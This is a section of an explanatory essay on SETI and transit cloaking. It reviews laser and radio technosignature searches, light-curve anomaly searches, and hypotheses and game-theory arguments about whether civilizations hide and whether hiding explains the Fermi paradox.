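### Plain laser pulses

A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *A Transit Signature for SETI?* (2016) asked why anyone with such a laser wouldn't just flash it at the other star. Another replied that alien astronomers would be watching for transits, so they would probably miss a signal sent at any other time.

Flashing the laser would reach more stars than a transit signal, which works only inside the planet's transit zone. A sender can aim pulses anywhere and repeat them on any day. Pulses need not take more energy either. Arnold estimates that sending them to 50,000 stars for ten hours each would take 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ watt-hours, or 2 to 2,000 megawatt-hours per star. The broadcast transit, at 6.9 megawatt-hours per star, is near the bottom of that range. Radio needs even less energy, at most 2 megawatt-hours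 per star.

An argument for using transits is that the observer needs no special equipment. Detecting pulses a billionth of a second long requires a fast light detector pointed at the right star, whereas a transit survey already records the brightness of more than 100,000 stars. But the survey must be able to detect the distortion in the transit, which Kepler could not have done for an Earth twin. For observers who already use high-resolution spectrographs, a steady laser of a few megawatts would be simpler, since Tellis and Marcy could have detected one at many of the stars they examined.

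### Radio searches timed to planets

Astronomers have searched for signals during transits, though at radio wavelengths. *A Green Bank Telescope search for narrowband technosignatures* (Sheikh, Kanodia and colleagues, 2022) describes the first radio search planned to coincide with transits. On 25 March 2018, the team spent six hours observing 12 planets discovered by Kepler, between about 390 and 3,200 light-years away. They switched between pairs of planets every few minutes, because a signal that appears in both directions almost certainly comes from Earth.

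The team's software found about 2.5 million signals, of which some 340,000 seemed to come from only one direction. Volunteers ruled out 99.6 percent of these by eye. After further checks, the team thought two signals were worth observing again but did not count either as a technosignature. The scans covered only about 5 percent of each transit, and a transmitter would have needed more than 60 times the power of the former Arecibo radar to be detectable at all 12 targets.

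Barrett, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *Breakthrough Listen*, searched archival data from the Parkes radio telescope in Australia for signals from 27 planets that were about to pass behind their stars or were just emerging. A transmission from such a planet should stop when the star blocks it, which would help to identify its source. The team found 1,954,880 signals. Automatic filters left 14,639, all of which turned out to be human interference. The telescope didn't observe the planets during transits, so the result doesn't test Kipping and Teachey's idea of the transit as a meeting time.

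### Searches of light curves

Kipping later helped build a tool for finding strange transits. Most planet-hunting software looks for a box-shaped dip, but *The Weird Detector* (Wheeler and Kipping, 2019) describes a program that looks for repeating signals of any shape. It cuts a light curve into equal lengths and overlays them, trying 26,492 periods from six hours to 50 days. It gives a high score to periods at which the pieces agree closely and the star's brightness changes only briefly.

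The search covered 161,786 Kepler stars. After removing known objects, the researchers had 4,426 signals. They picked out 52 by eye, then rejected 20 as false. Most of the remaining 32 looked like pairs of stars on elongated orbits, single transits of large objects, or a comet passing through Kepler's view. In *Hundreds of new periodic signals detected in the first year of TESS*, Chakraborty, Wheeler and Kipping (2020) repeated the search on 248,301 TESS light curves, with periods of up to 15 days. They found 377 new signals and classed 313 as likely pairs of stars eclipsing each other.

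Neither search was a good test for broadcast transits. Both teams wanted new objects, so they removed known planet candidates before inspecting the results. That would have excluded any catalogued planet whose transits were missing their slopes. The program used in the Kepler search also smoothed each light curve over 0.2 percent of the orbital period on either side of every point. For a ten-day orbit, that is 29 minutes on each side, enough to blur a sudden drop in brightness.

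In *Technosignatures in Transit*, Wright and Kipping (2019) called for a systematic search of Kepler and TESS data for anomalous transits. The search would give the first reliable upper limits on how common large artificial structures are.

*The Robots are Coming* (Croft 2026) reviews the searches of Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded programme that looks for extraterrestrial technology. Its team has searched data from TESS's main mission with software that picks out unusual light curves, and added simulated transits of giant structures to test which ones the software could detect. Another group trained a neural network on 100,000 simulated transits to work out an object's outline from its light curve. Researchers have also looked for more stars like Boyajian's Star, whose irregular dips of up to 20 percent once prompted talk of alien structures. Later observations showed that the depth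 of the dips varied with colour, which ruled out solid objects. A search of 63 million stars found 81 new candidates with unusual dips, most likely caused by dust or companion stars with disks. Croft reports no confirmed technosignature from any of this work.

None of these teams reports a search specifically for missing ingress and egress. Croft doesn't mention one either, though he concentrates on Breakthrough Listen's own projects. Kepler's giant planets would be the obvious place to look. Software that fits transits usually allows only real values of the impact parameter, so for a transit without ingress and egress it would probably return a central crossing and a poor fit. An astronomer could begin with the planets whose ingress and egress fit worst.

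## Whether civilizations would hide, and whether hiding explains the silence

At lunch in Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The Fermi paradox, named after that question, is the apparent conflict between the expectation that civilizations are common and the absence of evidence for any. Crawford (2026) explains in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that the absence seems odd because rocky planets in the galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average, while Earth is only about 4.5 billion. If life is common and technology usually takes as long to appear as it did here, other civilizations should have an average head start of 2.5 billion years. A civilization could spread through the galaxy in 5 to 50 million years, according to estimates cited by Gato-Rivera (2006) in *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary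 and Brane World*.

One possible explanation for the silence is that other civilizations exist but stay hidden. At least four versions of this idea are older than the transit cloak or independent of it.

### Four ideas about hiding

In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent suggests that evolution might work on a cosmic scale. Species that advertise themselves would tend to die out because others come to take their planets, so the typical survivor would be hard to see. A species wouldn't have to hide deliberately; it might survive because it lacked the intelligence or interest to announce itself.

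Gato-Rivera proposed the Undetectability Conjecture in 2003, in *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture*. According to the conjecture, all sufficiently advanced civilizations choose to camouflage their planets for security, because they know that some of the others are aggressive. Outsiders would get false data about a planet's temperature or atmosphere. The biocloak, which hides the gases linked to life, would be one way to do this.

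The dark forest hypothesis, named after Liu Cixin's science fiction, is that civilizations stay silent because any other civilization that found them would have a reason to strike first and might destroy them.

Under the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, civilizations hide for our sake rather than out of fear. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) compares Earth in this scenario to a wildlife preserve that extraterrestrials observe without interfering.

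Hiding a planet with lasers would be easiest under the zoo hypothesis, because each civilization would have to hide only from Earth, whereas in a dark forest it would have to hide from everyone.

### What Kipping and Teachey claim

Kipping and Teachey claim that hiding a transit is feasible and that some civilizations may want to do it. They don't claim that cloaks explain the Fermi paradox, and they concede that a truly xenophobic civilization might not bother with a cloak, since its star's wobble would still reveal the planet.

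In *How could we build an invisibility cloak to hide Earth*, Kipping (2016) describes the cloak as a kind of insurance policy. A civilization finds the nearby planets that could support life and aims a cloak at each, in case anyone ever evolves there. This gives it time to observe its neighbours and choose when to reveal itself.

Kipping said no when Johnston asked him whether humanity should try to hide. In his own article, Kipping wrote that whether to hide Earth or advertise it "is something we should all decide together".

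Kipping also doubts that hiding would achieve much. He told Big Think that any advanced civilization in the galaxy probably already knows that Earth has life, because the oxygen in its atmosphere is visible from far away. Only those within about 200 light-years could know about its industry, since light from the industrial era has travelled no further.

### The argument from fear

To explain the silence, the fear of discovery has to lead nearly every civilization to hide successfully. The argument can be set out in five premises:

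1. Discovery by another civilization is dangerous.
2. Civilizations believe that it is.
3. They can afford to cloak their planets.
4. A cloak works against the civilizations they fear.
5. Nearly all civilizations hide, so astronomers see none.

### How dangerous discovery would be

Kipping sets out the usual reasoning in the Big Think interview. A civilization can transmit or hide, and other civilizations may be friendly or hostile. Transmitting to friendly civilizations brings some benefit, which he scores as +1. Transmitting to hostile ones could mean extinction, which he scores as minus infinity or some very large negative number. Hiding scores zero in both cases, so by this reasoning it is the better choice.

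Hiding can be the better choice even if the possible loss is finite. If *p* is the chance that the others are hostile and *L* is the loss as a multiple of the benefit of peaceful contact, transmitting is worth (1 − *p*) − *pL*. If hiding is worth zero, it is better whenever *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. With a one in a thousand chance of hostility, hiding is better if the loss is more than 999 times as large as the benefit, and many people would consider extinction a much greater loss than that.

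Kipping objects that other civilizations may find Earth whether or not it transmits. If a fraction *q* of them would, hiding makes no difference for that fraction, and its advantage is multiplied by 1 − *q*. Some advantage remains unless *q* is 1, but if *q* is close to 1 and the loss from being found is finite, even a modest drawback of hiding could outweigh it.

The scores also don't explain why anyone would attack. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) offer a reason that doesn't depend on greed or malice. They argue that two civilizations couldn't learn each other's languages by exchanging signals, because people learn what words mean by seeing how others use them in a shared setting. The two civilizations would be unable to reassure each other and could fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which each attacks for fear that the other will.

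Suppose, using invented numbers, that mutual peace is worth 4 to each side and attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 2 to the attacker. If both attack, each gets −5, and a peaceful side that is attacked gets −10. Both sides do best if both stay peaceful. But staying peaceful is the better bet only for a side that is more than about 71 percent sure the other will too. At even odds, attacking is the safer choice, which game theorists call risk-dominant.

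Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to human survival, and that even the location of another civilization would be dangerous information to spread. Their analysis is informal and includes only two players.

More civilizations could change the outcome. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen, and that something may be stopping them from attacking. If both sides reasoned this way, each would expect the other to hold back, and they would avoid the trap. In the example above, each side would have to be more than 71 percent confident that the other would hold back.

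*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) gives the most formal treatment of the question. In Dam's model, a civilization has located a neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither, but can never be sure that it has found everyone nearby. Dam measures each option by the civilization's expected survival time, in time steps.

In one of his examples, the neighbour is certain to attack at every step after the first. Over three steps, striking first gives an expected survival of 2.63 steps, against 1.91 for doing neither, provided nobody else acts. But an unseen third party might punish a strike, or help a civilization that held back. Striking is certain to remain the better choice only if the civilization thinks the chance of a third party acting is 44.5 percent or less. Above that, the better choice depends on what it thinks the third party would do. With 200 steps after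 the first, the threshold falls to 3.9 percent.

This weakens any general case for striking first, but it doesn't show that peace is safer. Without assumptions about the third parties, the threshold is below one half for every option, including collaboration. The result doesn't apply to a civilization that knows every option but one would destroy it. It also concerns what to do after finding a neighbour, so a civilization worried about unseen third parties might still prefer to stay hidden from them.

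Kent identifies a similar problem in his own hypothesis. An attacker risks exposing itself, because others may notice that a conspicuous species has gone quiet and wonder who silenced it. If that risk deters every attacker, the conspicuous species survives. But even a species that avoids notice might destroy a conspicuous neighbour for fear of the attention that neighbour attracts. Kent admits it isn't clear that competition would usually end in silence.

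Formal work therefore supports the claim that discovery could be dangerous, but doesn't establish that it usually would be. Baum and colleagues add that any civilization humans met would probably be far more advanced and would almost certainly win a fight. They also suggest that slow communication between stars might make interstellar war too hard to coordinate.

### Whether civilizations would agree, and what it would cost

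Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that any civilization would want to preserve itself, whatever its ultimate goals. That seems likely, but it doesn't follow that every civilization would hide. Humans want to survive, yet they have broadcast radio for about a century and deliberately sent several messages to the stars. Stephen Hawking thought this was risky, but others have gone ahead anyway. A civilization as divided as ours might never agree to stay silent, let alone do so for thousands of years.

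The power needed is a smaller obstacle. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that a truly fearful civilization couldn't trust any planetary system, and might have to hide from thousands of them. At Kipping and Teachey's average of 87 kilowatts per target, cloaking Earth from the 1,402 stars that Kaltenegger and Faherty found in the transit zone would take about 122 megawatts on average, or about 30 if the published laser power is four times too high. The transits fall on different dates, so only about two beams would be on at a typical moment, and the same lasers could hide Earth from many stars.

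Wider beams would require more power, and so would hiding from more distant stars. Hiding from the roughly 100,000 Sun-like stars in Heller and Pudritz's model would take an average of 8,700 megawatts, the output of eight or nine large nuclear reactors. A civilization with somewhat more resources than ours could supply that. But these figures are for the broadband cloak, which a spectrograph can detect.

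### Who a cloak would fool

Another Centauri Dreams reader pointed out that a cloak would work best against the least dangerous observers. Astronomers it could fool would have roughly our level of technology and couldn't cross interstellar space to attack anyone. A civilization that could make the journey would surely have telescopes good enough to find the planet some other way.

Kipping's idea of insurance partly answers this objection. Observers who are harmless today may be dangerous in a thousand years, and a cloak could delay when they notice the planet. Judging by human experience, though, the delay could be short. Astronomers found planets by the wobble of their stars before they found any by transit. Fewer than 20 years after Kepler's launch in 2009, NASA is planning the Habitable Worlds Observatory to photograph Earth-like planets and take their spectra. A few decades isn't much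 when a single exchange of messages can take centuries. Cloaking against less advanced neighbours also doesn't fit the dark forest, where the main threat comes from someone stronger.

A cloak meant as a precaution has to start early, because it can't affect light that has already left. Light carrying signs of life in Earth's atmosphere crossed the galaxy long ago. If humans switched on a cloak today, astronomers 300 light-years away would go on seeing ordinary transits for another 300 years.

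If observers had already seen the planet transit, a cloak would make the transits stop, which would itself be a clue, as a third reader noted. Transits can end naturally when a planet's orbit tilts or the observer's star drifts out of the transit zone, but they would normally become shorter over many years first, so a sudden stop would attract attention. The plan works better if the cloak's light arrives before the observers have telescopes, as in Kipping's article, because they would have no earlier transits to compare. In the email that Centauri Dreams published, Kipping imagined a civilization that saw life on Earth long ago and cloaked itself before humans could look back.

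### Signals that a transit cloak leaves alone

A planet with technology gives off other signals. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away a civilization with present or planned human instruments could detect such signals from Earth. The table gives some of their results.

| Signal from Earth | Maximum range in light-years |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, at the power of the former Arecibo telescope | 12,000 |
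| NASA's radio transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Laser for communicating with spacecraft | 5.9 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution, at its 1980 peak | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

Most of these ranges are short. Wolf 359, at 7.9 light-years, is in the transit zone now, and astronomers there with our equipment could detect only the radar and the transmissions to spacecraft. Both are narrow beams, so an observer would have to be in their path at the right time. The radar signals have also not yet travelled anywhere near 12,000 light-years.

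Some observers, then, could detect Earth by its transits but not by its everyday technology, and a cloak would remove that clue. But a civilization that wanted to stay hidden would also have to give up powerful radar, or accept that a lucky observer thousands of light-years away might detect the radar signals. More advanced observers could presumably detect all of these signals from further away.

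### Whether nearly everyone would hide

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, point out that any mechanism meant to explain the silence has to be extremely reliable. In their example, 99 percent of civilizations destroy themselves, but the other 1 percent are still there to find. The same applies to hiding. If there are 1,000 civilizations and each has an independent 99 percent chance of hiding, about ten will be visible, and the chance that all 1,000 hide is roughly 1 in 23,000. Each would need a 99.93 percent chance of hiding to give an even chance of complete silence.

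If the galaxy had only 20 civilizations and each had a 99 percent chance of hiding, there would be an 82 percent chance that all of them hid, which would be enough to explain the silence. But with so few civilizations, the silence would hardly need explaining. Crawford calculates that even if 1,000 existed now, the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, and current searches might well miss it.

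Crawford thinks the zoo hypothesis is the most plausible way to reconcile the existence of many civilizations with the lack of evidence for them, but he doubts it because he sees no reason why separate civilizations would all obey the same rule. The same doubt applies to the dark forest hypothesis, in which civilizations hide out of fear. National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?* reports that experts consider it one of the less likely answers.

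Kent's version avoids this problem because civilizations don't have to agree on anything if the conspicuous ones die. It does require attackers who are thorough and quick, yet hard to see. Earth has been recognizable as a living planet for two billion years and apparently hasn't been attacked, which is some evidence against attackers who look for life. It is hardly evidence against attackers who look for radio signals, because they have had only about a century to notice us.

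Transit cloaking also can't explain the silence from most planetary systems. Only about 0.5 percent of Earth-like planets orbiting Sun-like stars would transit as seen from Earth. The rest have no transits to hide, yet astronomers have found no sign of technology in those systems either. Even an uncloaked transit wouldn't prove that a planet was inhabited. A perfect cloak would keep the planet out of the catalogues, but its inhabitants' radio signals would still reach Earth.

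Cloaks also don't explain why nobody has settled here. Crawford considers this the most puzzling part of the paradox, because a civilization that had taken over Earth in the distant past would have interrupted the evolution that led to humans. Hiding a home planet's transit doesn't stop its inhabitants from travelling to other stars. A civilization might stay at home for fear of discovery, but that decision would explain the absence of visitors even without a laser.

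### Explanations that don't need hiding

The silence may not need a special explanation. Sandberg and colleagues argue that it looks paradoxical mainly because people multiply single best guesses for quantities that nobody knows. They illustrate this with nine invented factors whose product is the chance of a civilization arising at a star. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the probability of having none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with the same average of 0.1, the probability of having none rises to 21 percent.

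When they combined published estimates for the real factors in a similar way, they found about a 30 percent chance that humans are alone in the galaxy. That figure depends on the guesses behind it, but at those odds an otherwise empty galaxy would not be very surprising.

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, favors a scenario in which the galaxy has a modest number of civilizations, none vastly more advanced than ours. In this scenario, they build no giant structures or permanent beacons, and they lose interest in exploring after finding a few others much like themselves. Like hiding, this explanation requires many civilizations to behave alike. Corbet attributes part of the similarity to limits on technology, which would apply to every civilization if such limits exist, but he acknowledges that the loss of interest in exploring may be the weakest part of his argument.

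### Whether some civilizations cloak

The claim that some civilizations cloak their planets requires far fewer assumptions. It would be true if even one did so, for any motive, including privacy or a wish not to disturb its neighbours. To hide from Earth alone, a civilization would need only one beam, which the laser searches so far could easily have missed.

Crawford suggests two kinds of evidence that could point to hidden civilizations. The first would be finding that planets with rich biospheres are common but never seeing technology on any of them. Civilizations may be hiding their technology, although technology might also just be rare. The second would be tiny fragments of manufactured material that drifted between the stars and settled in lunar soil. Lasers could not hide this debris, which a civilization would shed for a very long time if it mined asteroids or abandoned large structures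 in space.
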